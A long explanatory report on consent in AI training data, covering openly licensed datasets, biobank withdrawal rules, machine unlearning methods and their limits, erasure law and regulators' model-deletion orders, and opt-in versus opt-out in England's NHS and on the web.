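In June 2025 Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public domain text from thirty sources, including research papers, old books, government documents and program code. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on similar amounts of text without the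 licensing restriction. The Comma models were weaker on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because openly licensed collections have few of the blogs and hobby pages in which people explain ordinary things.

That result disproves the claim that a useful model needs unlicensed text, but it is weaker evidence about the largest models. At about four bytes per token, eight terabytes is roughly two trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3, in 2024, on about fifteen trillion. To reach that amount, a developer has to find more open text, repeat what it has, or generate some. MixtureVitae, a later dataset, adds generated exercises to mostly permissive sources, and its paper reports that small models trained on it come close to models trained on carefully filtered web pages. But if the generator was trained on the open web, the synthetic data brings back some of what the dataset left out.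 Adobe had a similar problem in 2024, when Bloomberg reported that about 5 per cent of the images used to train its image generator, Firefly, had come from other AI systems, including Midjourney. Adobe had advertised Firefly as the safe choice because it was trained on licensed pictures.

An open licence is also not quite consent to AI training. Someone who put an essay online in 2010 under a licence that asks only for credit agreed to let anyone reuse it, but had no reason to think of language models, which seldom give credit. And the licence comes from the author, not from the people the author wrote about.

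Even so, these experiments probably overstate how much developers would lose by respecting refusals. The Common Pile leaves out text by everyone who has not given permission, including the great majority who never expressed a view. A developer that left out only text by people who had said no would lose far less material.

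## Withdrawal after a model has been trained

Developers can leave out a person's text fairly easily if that person says no before training starts. But some people say yes and change their minds later, perhaps after they learn what the product is for, and by then their data have helped to set the weights. Biobanks faced this problem before AI developers did, because a volunteer gives blood once and researchers go on using it for decades.

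### Leaving a biobank

UK Biobank's half a million volunteers can leave at any time without giving a reason. UK Biobank offers them three levels of withdrawal:

- *No further contact.* The biobank stops writing to the person but keeps using her samples and data, and keeps collecting new information from her health records.
- *No further access.* It also stops collecting, but researchers can still use what it already has.
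- *No further use.* It destroys her samples and data, and researchers can no longer obtain them.

Even the third level has limits. The biobank tells volunteers that it may not be able to trace every remnant of a sample it has sent out, that it keeps some information for audits, and that it can't remove anyone from finished analyses (Melham, Moraia and colleagues, 2014, *The evolution of withdrawal*).

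Withdrawal works only because UK Biobank can still match each record to a participant. UK Biobank's *Access procedures* (2022) explains that the biobank gives each research project its own code numbers for the participants and keeps the key. If the biobank had completely anonymised the data, it could not tell a project which rows to delete.

UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) obliges researchers to deal "promptly and appropriately" with notices of no further use, but doesn't define "promptly". If they don't comply, the biobank may end the agreement and demand that they return or destroy the data. In *Handling of participant withdrawals in the future*, a discussion on the biobank's forum, one researcher listed the dates of the last four notices as May and September 2023, December 2024 and August 2025. A volunteer who withdrew just after the September 2023 notice could have waited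 fifteen months before that researcher heard about it.

UK Biobank's rules are now stricter. Most work on its data happens on an online platform run by the company DNAnexus. DNAnexus' *Updating Projects for Participant Withdrawal* gives a project 90 days after a request to replace the files that include the person who left. Researchers can keep using the old files during that time. The platform then removes them, and any calculation still using them fails. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* set 1 April 2026 as the start of enforcement. The platform replaces only the files it supplied, so researchers have to remove the person's data from files they made themselves.

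Copies outside the platform are harder to reach. A June 2026 report by UK Biobank's oversight committee describes how sellers offered participants' de-identified data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, though the committee believes nobody bought any (UK Biobank, 2026). According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*, many research groups still hold data they downloaded before 2024, and the report recommends removing these copies.

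Other projects let research already under way continue after a participant withdraws. Melham and colleagues report that Norway's HUNT study lets ongoing projects keep the data of people who leave. In England's Generation Study, which reads the genomes of newborn babies, parents who withdraw can't stop research that already uses their child's data, but no new research will use it (Genomics Education Programme, *The Generation Study*).

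A trained model doesn't clearly fall on either side of that line. The training is finished, like the research behind a published paper, but people may still run the model every day. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers keep a model trained on participants' records and share it, unless somebody could use it to retrieve those records or generate equivalent ones. Researchers must also return the learned parameters, which others can then use. The guidance has no rule for a participant who withdraws afterwards. Treating the model as a finished analysis seems right if it has learned only general patterns, but not if it can still disclose something about her, in which case the biobank already forbids sharing it.

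Some collections keep models where they were trained, which makes it easier to act on a later withdrawal because the host knows where every copy is. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* forbids researchers from exporting them. UK LLC (2025), which runs a secure research environment for data from long-running British population studies, doesn't currently allow exports either.

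### Is withdrawal an absolute right?

The right to withdraw was much narrower at first. Under the Nuremberg Code, a subject could end an experiment only if he had reached a state in which continuing seemed impossible to him. The Declaration of Helsinki dropped that condition, and a 2003 UNESCO declaration told researchers to handle the genetic data and samples of people who withdraw according to their wishes. The bioethicist Søren Holm writes that the resulting right is "unconditional and requires no explanation or justification". For biobanks, however, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei limits withdrawal to future use, in a passage quoted in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*.

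The right to withdraw from research protected people from unbearable experiments, but it doesn't obviously extend to stored samples or data records. Helgesson and Johnsson (2005), in *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples*, found no explicit argument for extending it in the guidelines they studied. They still concluded that autonomy, privacy, personal integrity and trust in research are reason enough to do so, and that the arguments against are inconclusive. But they didn't consider the right absolute, since participants should sometimes be free to waive it.

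Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, are more sceptical. One common justification for the right to withdraw is that consent must continue for as long as the research does, as it must in sex. They reply with the example of a furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds to a new hotel by 1 June or pay a penalty. By May he may be working only to avoid the penalty, but nobody thinks this invalidates the contract. They also argue that having had no duty to join does not give volunteers a right to leave, just as someone who freely offers to help a friend move a bureau may not let go halfway down the stairs.

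Schaefer and Wertheimer base the right to withdraw on unusual features of medical research. Volunteers know much less than researchers and can't foresee how burdensome a trial will be. They also can't spread the risk, whereas researchers can recruit a few extra people in case some leave. Research often invades the body, and it depends on public trust. Schaefer and Wertheimer conclude that these reasons don't readily cover data or samples that researchers already have. Information about a body isn't part of the body, and people don't think of their hair as part of themselves after it has been cut. A right to take data back would need other grounds, such as privacy, protection from discrimination or property.

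The right to leave an experiment rests partly on a person's control over their own body, and that reason does not carry over to data already used to train a model. The other reasons seem to carry over better. A woman who lent her voice to speech research in 2010 could hardly have foreseen programs that imitate a speaker from a short clip. She still knows far less than the developer does, and she has only one voice, while the developer can hire more speakers. These reasons support a right to stop new uses of her data, but with more room for exceptions than the right to leave an experiment, because her situation is less serious when nobody is physically restraining her.

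One possible exception is a waiver. Chwang argues in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* that people should normally be able to waive their rights, and that they can sometimes waive the right to withdraw. The usual reply, which Schaefer and Wertheimer take seriously, compares this right with the minimum wage, which would be worthless if employers could ask every applicant to give it up. Both arguments apply to voices. A professional actor with an agent can sensibly promise not to withdraw for two years in return for a higher fee, because a company won't build a product on a voice it may lose next week. Someone who ticks a box in a free app has no such bargaining power, so a waiver in the terms of service should not count.

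### Deleting one person exactly

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) asked what it would take to delete a person's data from a trained model. One of the four Stanford researchers who wrote it had received an email from UK Biobank saying that some participants no longer wanted their data used. The paper pointed out that researchers had trained thousands of models on the biobank's data.

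They define deletion by comparison with a model that never had the data:

R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D₋ᵢ)

D is the dataset, D₋ᵢ is the dataset without person i, and A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the trained model. The deletion procedure R takes the dataset, the model and the index i of the person who is leaving, and returns a new model. Because training is partly random, the condition compares probabilities rather than individual models. R must be exactly as likely to return any given model as training on D₋ᵢ is to produce it.

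Retraining from scratch always meets this condition, so the difficulty is the computation it takes. Some models are easy to correct. To remove a record from an average, you subtract its value from the total and divide again. If a program diagnoses patients by looking up the most similar past cases, you only need to delete the case. Ginart and colleagues developed two versions of k-means, a method that sorts records into groups around central points. One version rounds the position of each central point, so removing a single record rarely changes anything. On six datasets, the two versions handled deletions more than 100 times faster on average than recomputing everything.

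Exact deletion protects the person who withdraws, but not the people whose data remains. Ginart and colleagues observe that a program printing its whole dataset would satisfy exact deletion, because it could print the dataset again without the withdrawn person's data.

Large neural networks have no such shortcut, because every training step depends on the steps before it. Later in 2019, Lucas Bourtoule, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed dividing the data in advance. The developer splits the training set into, say, 20 *shards* of equal size, trains a separate model on each, and has the 20 models vote on every answer. If Mara's file is in shard 7, only model 7 was trained on it, so the developer retrains that model without it. This takes a twentieth of the computation of a full training run.

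The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If each request falls in a random shard, the chance that *n* requests all miss a given shard is 0.95ⁿ, so the average number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). Ten requests affect 8 shards on average, and 100 requests affect 19.9, practically all of them. A developer that handles each of the 100 requests as it arrives retrains one shard per request, which costs as much as five complete retrainings. Handling them together costs about one complete retraining, but people wait longer for their data to be removed.

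Using more shards would reduce the retraining. With 1,000 shards, 100 requests would affect only about 95, so the developer would retrain less than a tenth of the models. But each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data, which is too little for a good language model, and the developer would have to run every model for every answer. Sharding therefore suits small classifiers much better than chatbots. It works best if the developer can guess who is likely to withdraw, for example by putting the data of everyone with a revocable licence in the same shard.

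### Approximate unlearning

For large models, researchers have mostly tried *approximate unlearning*, which alters the finished model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. The simplest method runs training backwards on the material to forget, adding each small step to the weights instead of subtracting it, so the model gets worse at predicting that material. The developer usually alternates these steps with normal training on other text to preserve the model's general ability.

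Unlearning can easily go too far. Suppose a model trained on one of Mara's scripts gives the right next word a probability of 0.9 (an error of 0.11), while a model trained without the script would give it 0.2 (an error of 1.61). Unlearning should stop when the probability falls to about 0.2. If it pushes the probability down to 0.001, the error rises to 6.9, and anyone who compares the model's error on Mara's script with its error on similar scripts can see that somebody has removed something about her.

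The best way to test unlearning is to compare the result with a model retrained without the data. Retraining is expensive, so researchers test on small cases. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues published TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers on 200 invented authors, with 20 for each. Because the authors don't exist, no model has been trained on information about them beforehand. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, use an unlearning method to remove some, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. None of the methods they first tried produced a model close to that one.

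Passing such a test once isn't enough, because the forgotten material can come back. In a 2025 study of image classifiers, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues unlearned a set of examples until the models' accuracy on them fell to about 50 per cent. They then trained the models a little more, using only the data the models were supposed to keep, and accuracy on the forgotten examples rose to nearly 100 per cent. A model retrained from scratch without those examples stayed at about 50 per cent after the same extra training, so the examples' influence must have survived in the unlearned models.

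Language models behave similarly. In work presented in 2025, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues made a model forget the text of the Harry Potter books, then trained it on general information about the characters. The model again produced passages word for word. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues recovered knowledge from unlearned models without further training, by storing their weights with less precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. This raised the average share of knowledge the models retained, out of what they were meant to lose, from 21 to 83 per cent.

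These results matter because customers often fine-tune and compress models. A model that passed every test on the day of release could later reproduce the script of someone who had withdrawn consent. Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one may help. Bruce Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that this makes forgetting harder to reverse, though it takes much more computing than changing the weights. Leaving material out from the start also holds up better than removing it later. In another 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, much longer than models with other safeguards added after training.

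### Models with removable parts

A third approach is to build a model from parts that data owners can withdraw. In July 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released FlexOlmo, a language model with 37 billion weights. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model made of several modules and a small component, called a router, that selects which modules process each piece of text. Each data owner starts from the same public model, separately trains a module on its own private data, and hands over the module without the data. An owner who wants to leave asks the operator to switch off its module, and the rest of the model keeps working without retraining.

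The institute tested the design with public data and seven specialised collections standing in for private data. Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored on average 41 per cent better, in relative terms, than the module trained on public data alone, and about 10 per cent better than earlier ways of merging separately trained models. When the researchers removed the module trained on news, the model got worse at a news task but hardly changed on unrelated ones.

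That is the right result for withdrawal, since removing a contribution that made a difference should affect what the model can do. But the design gives control to the owner of a collection, not to the people in it. If Mara's station contributed a module trained on its archive, the station could withdraw the module, but Mara could only ask the station to withdraw it or retrain it without her. Withdrawing it would also remove every other presenter. And if the operator publishes the modules, as the institute did with FlexOlmo, anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it.

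### What erasure law requires

In Europe, withdrawing consent and having data erased are separate rights. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so training a model under valid consent remains lawful even if the person later withdraws. The right to erasure in Article 17 applies, among other cases, when the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains, when she objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue, or when the company processed her data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair.

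UK Biobank asked every volunteer for consent, but its legal ground for processing their data is legitimate interests. The *Access procedures* say that volunteers are still free to withdraw for any reason. Volunteers who leave therefore rely mainly on a promise from the biobank that goes beyond what the law requires. A commercial developer that relies on the same legal ground doesn't have to make that promise.

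Article 17 covers the model itself only if the weights contain personal data about her, and European regulators disagree about whether weights can. The British regulator, the ICO, thinks they can. Most AI developers who responded to its consultation said that retraining a model to erase someone was impractical or technically infeasible, and proposed filtering the outputs instead, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. Civil society groups replied that a model is unlawful if its developer can't respect people's rights, and that the developer must retrain it on data it may use. The ICO agreed with them about filters, which "do not actually remove the data from the model". It told developers to have a way of handling requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. It warned that their processing may be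 unlawful if they lack effective tools for this.

It didn't say which tools would be good enough. It complained that developers had sent no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures, and that the responses on machine unlearning were mostly theoretical. It also held that a developer can't avoid its obligations simply by saying that it doesn't know whose data it holds. The developer has to show that it can't identify the person, and let her send more information to help it find her data.

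### Orders to destroy models

American regulators have gone further in a few cases and made companies destroy models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used some of its customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had misled customers about when it used face recognition, and that it had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face embeddings it had made without express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

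In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government said the company had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from them.

These orders cover what companies made from the data, which is what people who refuse usually want. They also take away the profit from breaking the rules, since a company can't just pay a fine and keep the product. But they were settlements with a government agency about deception or missing permission, and one person who changes her mind can't obtain such an order. Both companies had gathered the data from their own customers, so it was clear whose data had been used. Nobody knows whether a regulator would demand the same for a general model with hundreds of millions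 of users because a small part of its training data was unlawful. European regulators can do so in principle, since the EDPB's 2024 opinion lists erasing the model among the possible measures.

A milder order limits how a company can use the data in future. In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million to settle claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings and had failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. The order forbids Amazon to create or improve its products with voice data that people have asked it to delete, but Amazon didn't have to destroy Alexa's existing speech models.

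### If removal is impossible

Developers who call removal impractical are appealing to an old principle, that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do:

1. A person has a duty to do something only if it is possible.
2. A developer can't remove one person's influence from a trained model.
3. So it has no duty to remove it.

The second premise, that honoring her withdrawal is impossible, is usually false as stated, because the developer can retrain the model without her data or stop using it. The objection is really that either option would cost too much. That is a fair objection, but it has to be weighed against her claim, whereas impossibility would end the discussion.

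Sometimes removal is impossible, as when thousands of people have downloaded the weights. But the developer created that impossibility, so it still owes something to the person who asked for removal. Suppose a man borrows a painting and sells it to a stranger he can't trace. He can't return it, so he owes the owner its value and an apology instead, and he can't keep the money from the sale.

The reply works only if the developer wronged her in creating the situation. Suppose a company told a volunteer before she agreed that it would train and publish a model, and that she could withdraw her recordings at any time but nobody could remove them from models already published. If she understood this, she accepted the limit, as UK Biobank's volunteers accept that finished analyses will stand. The company owes her no more than it promised. A company that promised deletion is in a much worse position.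 So is one that never asked, since it chose a method that made it impossible to honour a refusal and then used that method as an excuse.

If withdrawal always required destroying the model, one contributor among 100 million could veto a model that the rest want to keep. Even a developer at fault need not always destroy the model. The developer should choose a remedy that fits how much the model depends on the contributor's data and how the model could still affect her.

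The important duty therefore comes before training, when the developer can record which files came from whom, keep sensitive collections in separate modules, and decide not to publish weights that it may have to recall. UK Biobank can honour withdrawals because it kept the key that links people to their records. A rule that excuses developers whenever removal is technically impossible would reward those who made no such preparations. The EU's pending reform comes close to such a rule with its exception for stray health data that a company can't delete. It would be better to grant the exception only to companies that can show what they did in advance to make deletion possible.

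### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Her influence on the model | Main drawback | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | Gone, unless copies or distilled models survive | Everyone loses the model | A model built mainly on her, or built unlawfully |
| Retrain without her | Gone | Costly for large models | Small models and sensitive data |
| Switch off a module | Gone, if her data were only in that module | Removes everyone else in the module | The owner of a whole collection |
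| Approximate unlearning | Weaker, but may return | Hard to verify | Passages the model has memorised |
| Filter the outputs | Unchanged | Users can get around filters | A stopgap |
| Leave her out of the next model | Unchanged until the old model retires | She has to wait | A general model in which her share is tiny |

Suppose Mara had agreed to be the voice of the assistant, recorded twenty hours of speech, and withdrawn a year later. The developer made her voice model by fine-tuning a general one, so it can delete the fine-tuned weights, keep the general model and record another presenter. That takes a few weeks and removes nearly everything she would want removed, so the developer has no good reason to refuse, unless she sold the voice for a fixed term. If the developer has also trained a second model on her synthetic voice, it must delete that model too, or the first deletion achieves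 little.

The older speech model was trained on millions of broadcasts, including hers, so retraining it for her alone would be disproportionate. The developer should instead delete its copies of her programmes, leave them out of the next model, and stop the old one from imitating her in the meantime.

Filters of that kind are reasonable for a few months but a poor permanent solution, because they have drawbacks of their own. To block Mara's voice, the developer has to keep a template of it, so it still holds data about her after she asked for her data to be deleted. Filters also affect other people. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-sentence whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, and David Mayer, a name that many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake.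 And since the information is still in the weights, a user who gets around the filter has access to all of it.

How long Mara waits depends on the developer's schedule. Suppose the developer starts training a new model every six months, takes three months to finish it, and then retires the old one. If she asks at a random time, she waits an average of three months for the next training run and three more for the release, so six months in total and nine at most. UK Biobank gives researchers 90 days, but a person could reasonably accept the longer wait for a model in which her share is tiny. If the developer keeps selling the old model indefinitely, leaving her out of the next one doesn't end the use she withdrew from, so the developer should tell her the date it will retire the old model.

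## Opt-in and opt-out

Unlike people who withdraw, most people never tell the developer what they want, because nobody asked them or because they threw the letter away. An *opt-in* rule requires the developer to leave these people out, while an *opt-out* rule lets it use their data until they refuse.

Suppose a developer wants to train a diagnostic model on the medical records of 1,000,000 people and writes to them all. Of these, 50,000 refuse, 350,000 agree and 600,000 never answer. The developer can use 350,000 records under opt-in and 950,000 under opt-out. The two rules differ only in how they treat the 600,000 people who never answered.

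### When silence amounts to a yes

In a 1976 article the philosopher A. John Simmons described a chairman who tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have agreed to Tuesday as surely as if they had raised their hands. Defenders of opt-out apply the same reasoning to data:

1. People who stay silent consent if they know that silence will count as a yes, can refuse easily, have time to do so, and can expect others to honour a refusal.
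2. The people whose data the developer wants are in that position.
3. So their silence is consent.

The first premise is plausible. Some people will stay silent out of laziness, but a board member might do the same, and the others would still expect that member to attend on Tuesday. If any of the four conditions is missing, something other than agreement better explains the silence. For example, people who know that nobody reads objections have no reason to send one.

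The second premise is a claim about facts. If it is false, an opt-out rule needs some justification other than consent.

### England's health records

England is a good place to see how opt-out works in practice, because its National Health Service (NHS) has relied on it for years. In 2013 NHS England, the body that runs the service, announced care.data, a plan to copy records from family doctors (GPs) into a central database for research and planning. In January 2014 it sent every household a leaflet with no opt-out form, and in a BBC poll a month later only 29 per cent of adults remembered receiving the leaflet. NHS England postponed the scheme within weeks, and the government abandoned it in 2016.

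People know little more today. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 British adults, in which 36 per cent didn't know that they could opt out and 21 per cent were unsure. While 27 per cent thought they had opted out, the official figure for England was 5.62 per cent. The two figures cover slightly different populations, but roughly four in five of those who believe they have opted out are probably wrong. Their failure to opt out can't be treated as consent, because they think they have already refused.

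Refusing is also complicated because England has two main opt-outs. The GP opt-out stops a family doctor's records from leaving the practice for research or planning. The national data opt-out covers confidential patient information that the NHS already holds centrally or in hospitals. Until 2018 a family could use one paper form for both. Since then, according to medConfidential (2026), a medical privacy campaign group, parents have had to give the GP a paper form, opt out online for each person aged 13 or over, and post a different form for younger children. When the NHS made this change, it wrote to the people who had already refused but not to the other 55 million.

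In 2021 the NHS tried again to collect GP records, under the name General Practice Data for Planning and Research. It announced the plan on 12 May and gave patients until 23 June to refuse. After an outcry, it extended the deadline and then shelved the plan. Over the same period the share of patients with a national opt-out rose from 2.2 to about 5.4 per cent, while the share with a GP opt-out rose only from 2.59 to 3.3 per cent. Only the GP opt-out would have kept these records at the practice. medConfidential blames NHS England, which clearly signposted only the national opt-out. If most of the new refusers were reacting to the plan, more than three quarters of them had used the wrong opt-out.

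The NHS has not always honoured objections made on the right form either. In 2016 the British regulator, the ICO, found that the NHS's data agency had kept sharing the records of about 700,000 people who had objected. Two years later ministers admitted that a software supplier's error had hidden the refusals of another 150,000 patients.

Despite these failures, members of the public who studied the opt-out rule mostly accepted it, on conditions that the NHS does not yet meet. For NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025), 106 people who had known almost nothing about the system spent 18 hours studying the subject with doctors, researchers and privacy groups. They widely agreed that the NHS should keep an opt-out system, and 77 per cent would remove the right to opt out of planning and service improvement. But they wanted to keep that right for research, and they asked for one simple place to choose,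 occasional reminders and a public campaign.

### What the silent would have said

Opt-out can also be defended as a guess about what people want, but the guess assumes that people who don't reply have similar views to those who do. Of the 400,000 people who answered the developer's letter, 350,000 agreed, or 87.5 per cent. If the 600,000 who didn't answer had the same views, 87.5 per cent of them would agree too. But medConfidential cites polls in which nearly half the public says it would opt out after reading a neutral description of the current rules. If half of the 1,000,000 would refuse, and 50,000 already have, then 450,000 of the 600,000 silent people would refuse as well.

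| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Records the developer gets | 350,000 | 950,000 |
| Mistakes if 87.5% of the silent would agree | 525,000 willing people left out | 75,000 unwilling people included |
| Mistakes if 25% of the silent would agree | 150,000 willing people left out | 450,000 unwilling people included |

Including an unwilling person and leaving out a willing one are not equally bad mistakes. Suppose the first is *w* times as bad as the second, and a share *p* of the silent would agree. Opt-out then does less harm than opt-in when *p* is greater than *w* / (1 + *w*). If the mistakes were equally bad, more than half of the silent would have to be willing. If including an unwilling person is nine times as bad, more than 90 per cent must be, so even the optimistic 87.5 per cent is not enough.

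*w* depends on what the developer is doing. It might be close to 1 for a study on a secure NHS computer that publishes only averages. It is far higher for a synthetic copy of someone's voice, because the developer loses little by leaving out one speaker, while a speaker copied against her will may lose control of how she sounds. So the same million letters could justify opt-out for the study and opt-in for the voice.

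### Who is missing

Opt-in usually distorts the data more than opt-out. Suppose 6 per cent of the people who agree have diabetes, compared with 12 per cent of everyone else, perhaps because ill people have less energy to answer letters. The true rate is 9.9 per cent, but the developer sees 6 per cent under opt-in and 9.8 per cent under opt-out. Registrations at Hamburg's cancer registry collapsed after it had to seek consent, which shows how large the effect of opt-in can be.

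Researchers have also warned about the smaller gaps that opt-outs leave. Strongman explored those gaps in a hypothetical study and links the rise in refusals in 2021 to the government-led plan for a central database. medConfidential replies that warnings of damage have never come true. It says that England's cancer registry survived despite officials' predictions of catastrophe, and that refusal rates hardly vary between rich and poor areas. That is reassuring about averages, but even with a national rate of 5 per cent, the rate in a small group can be much higher. If 60 per cent of a minority of 10,000 refuse, a model will learn from only 4,000 of them.

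Such groups might include transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse. In the NHS England discussions, these people were especially worried about misuse of their data, and they thought the right to refuse was essential however secure the computers were. Opt-in would probably leave even more of them out of the data, and taking away their right to refuse would confirm their fears. The better response is to find out what worries them and change it.

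### Opting out of Palantir

In 2023 NHS England gave the American data company Palantir a £330 million contract for the Federated Data Platform, which connects hospital systems so that staff can manage operating theatres, diagnoses and discharges. Palantir is controversial partly because it works for the American military and immigration authorities. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a letter from the minister James Frith to a parliamentary committee. According to the letter, there were about 20,000 extra national opt-outs after the platform was announced in 2023 and about 60,000 more in the four months before August 2026. Frith attributed the recent rise to media interest. The survey of May 2026 is consistent with his explanation, as 41 per cent of those who remembered news about Palantir said it made them more likely to opt out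 or stay opted out.

The 60,000 are only about 0.1 per cent of England's population, but Frith worries that patients who stop sharing data could undermine the government's health plan. According to the letter, the 2021 plan raised the opt-out rate from below 1 per cent to above 5 per cent. The starting figure looks too low, because NHS statistics showed 1.6 million national opt-outs in July 2018, nearly 3 per cent of patients.

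In a written answer of 4 June 2026, published by UK Parliament (2026), the health department said that the national data opt-out does not currently apply to products in the platform, mostly because hospitals use them for patients' own care. Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025) includes an earlier answer to the same effect, which adds that the platform's national part holds no confidential patient information. So a patient who opts out because of Palantir still has her data in its software, but the opt-out removes them from medical research, which she may have been glad to support.

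She also has the right to object under Article 21 of the UK GDPR. About 44,000 people had used it by the end of September, according to Stanciuc's *Palantir NHS data platform* (2026). The NHS can reject an objection if it has compelling grounds, and running hospitals is a strong one. In November the government decided to keep the contract until March 2029. A doctor quoted in Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) called this "a missed opportunity" to start ending the company's role in the NHS.

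Hospitals can hardly run on software that leaves out one patient in twenty, so it makes sense that the opt-out doesn't cover direct care. But the NHS offers only a single broad refusal to people with several different worries. If people could allow research but refuse a particular company, the NHS would have a more accurate record of their wishes and research would lose less data.

### Foresight

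Foresight is an AI model that predicts a patient's next diagnosis from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Health Data Research UK, a national research institute, and its university partners trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside NHS England's secure computer system. They announced it in May 2025. The GP records came from a collection that the NHS had set up in 2020 only for Covid-19 research. GPs' representatives protested that they had not known about the project, and NHS England paused it. medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that July.

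Whether a patient's opt-out applied depended on which one they had used. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* describes the national opt-out as covering "confidential patient information", and in practice the NHS does not apply it to data without names. *Approval standards and guidelines upholding objections under the national data opt-out*, from Britain's public health agency, UKHSA, likewise applies it to releases of confidential data, with exceptions such as patients' own care. According to medConfidential, the GP opt-out applied to the pandemic collection but the national one did not.

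If so, people who had used only the national opt-out were in Foresight's training data. In March 2025 about 3.46 million patients had a national opt-out and 2 million had a GP opt-out. Even if everyone with a GP opt-out also had a national one, that would still leave more than 1.4 million people whose records went into the model after they had told the NHS not to use their data for research. medConfidential is a fierce critic of the project, but its account fits the official rule.

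The national opt-out lets patients refuse the use of their records for research and planning, and removing their names doesn't change that purpose. The defence for using de-identified records anyway is that nobody can recognise the patients. This may satisfy a patient who feared exposure, but it ignores the refusal of one who didn't want to contribute to the research, even if the records are perfectly anonymous. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) also disputes the claim of anonymity, because de-identified data legally remain personal data and a long sequence of dated diagnoses can be as distinctive as a fingerprint. If the NHS wants to use de-identified records despite an opt-out, it should say so on the page where people opt out.

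### Signals on the web

Website owners can refuse through a file called robots.txt, in use since 1994, which lists which automated programs may copy which pages. An owner who wants no AI training has to name each company's crawler, so the file misses new companies' crawlers until the owner adds them. Newer signals are meant to fix this. Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, add a line to the file that forbids training by anyone, and the TDM Reservation Protocol can attach conditions to single pages or files. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) compares ten such tools and proposals.

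These signals matter under European law. A 2019 EU copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. Online, the reservation should be "machine-readable". The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. Courts still disagree about whether the exception covers training, as the Munich ruling on song lyrics showed.

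Courts also disagree about which signals count. A German court suggested that a refusal written in ordinary English might be machine-readable, since computers can now read English, but the appeal court called this disputed. A Dutch court found a robots.txt file that blocked only some AI crawlers insufficient. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted tools between December 2025 and January 2026 but had not published one by October 2026. Until it does, owners and developers can't be sure which refusals are valid or where they should appear.

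In practice developers have missed many refusals. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion links to captioned images that is used to train image models. It estimates that about 122 million of the English samples carry a copyright notice and that 9 to 13 per cent of all samples have a watermark. Among samples from the 50 most common sites, 60 per cent came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. A copyright notice is a weaker statement than a refusal of AI training, but owners might also have expressed a refusal in a watermark or in a site's terms. The collection process keeps the address of each image file, which is often on another company's server, but discards the address of the page where the image appeared, so anything the owner wrote on that page is lost.

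### Whose decision a signal expresses

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) traces who writes websites' refusals of AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda's software visited 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and compared their files with the templates of known web companies. The share of sites that refused AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Web companies' default settings accounted for 78 per cent of the refusals on the Czech list and 71 per cent on the Slovak one.

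Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. By default, its settings allow search engines and forbid AI training. Archived copies show that the line forbidding training appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026. About 60 per cent of Czech Shoptet shops now carry it. When a company offers a similar setting that owners must switch on themselves, at most 2.1 per cent do. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate of refusal would drop from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent.

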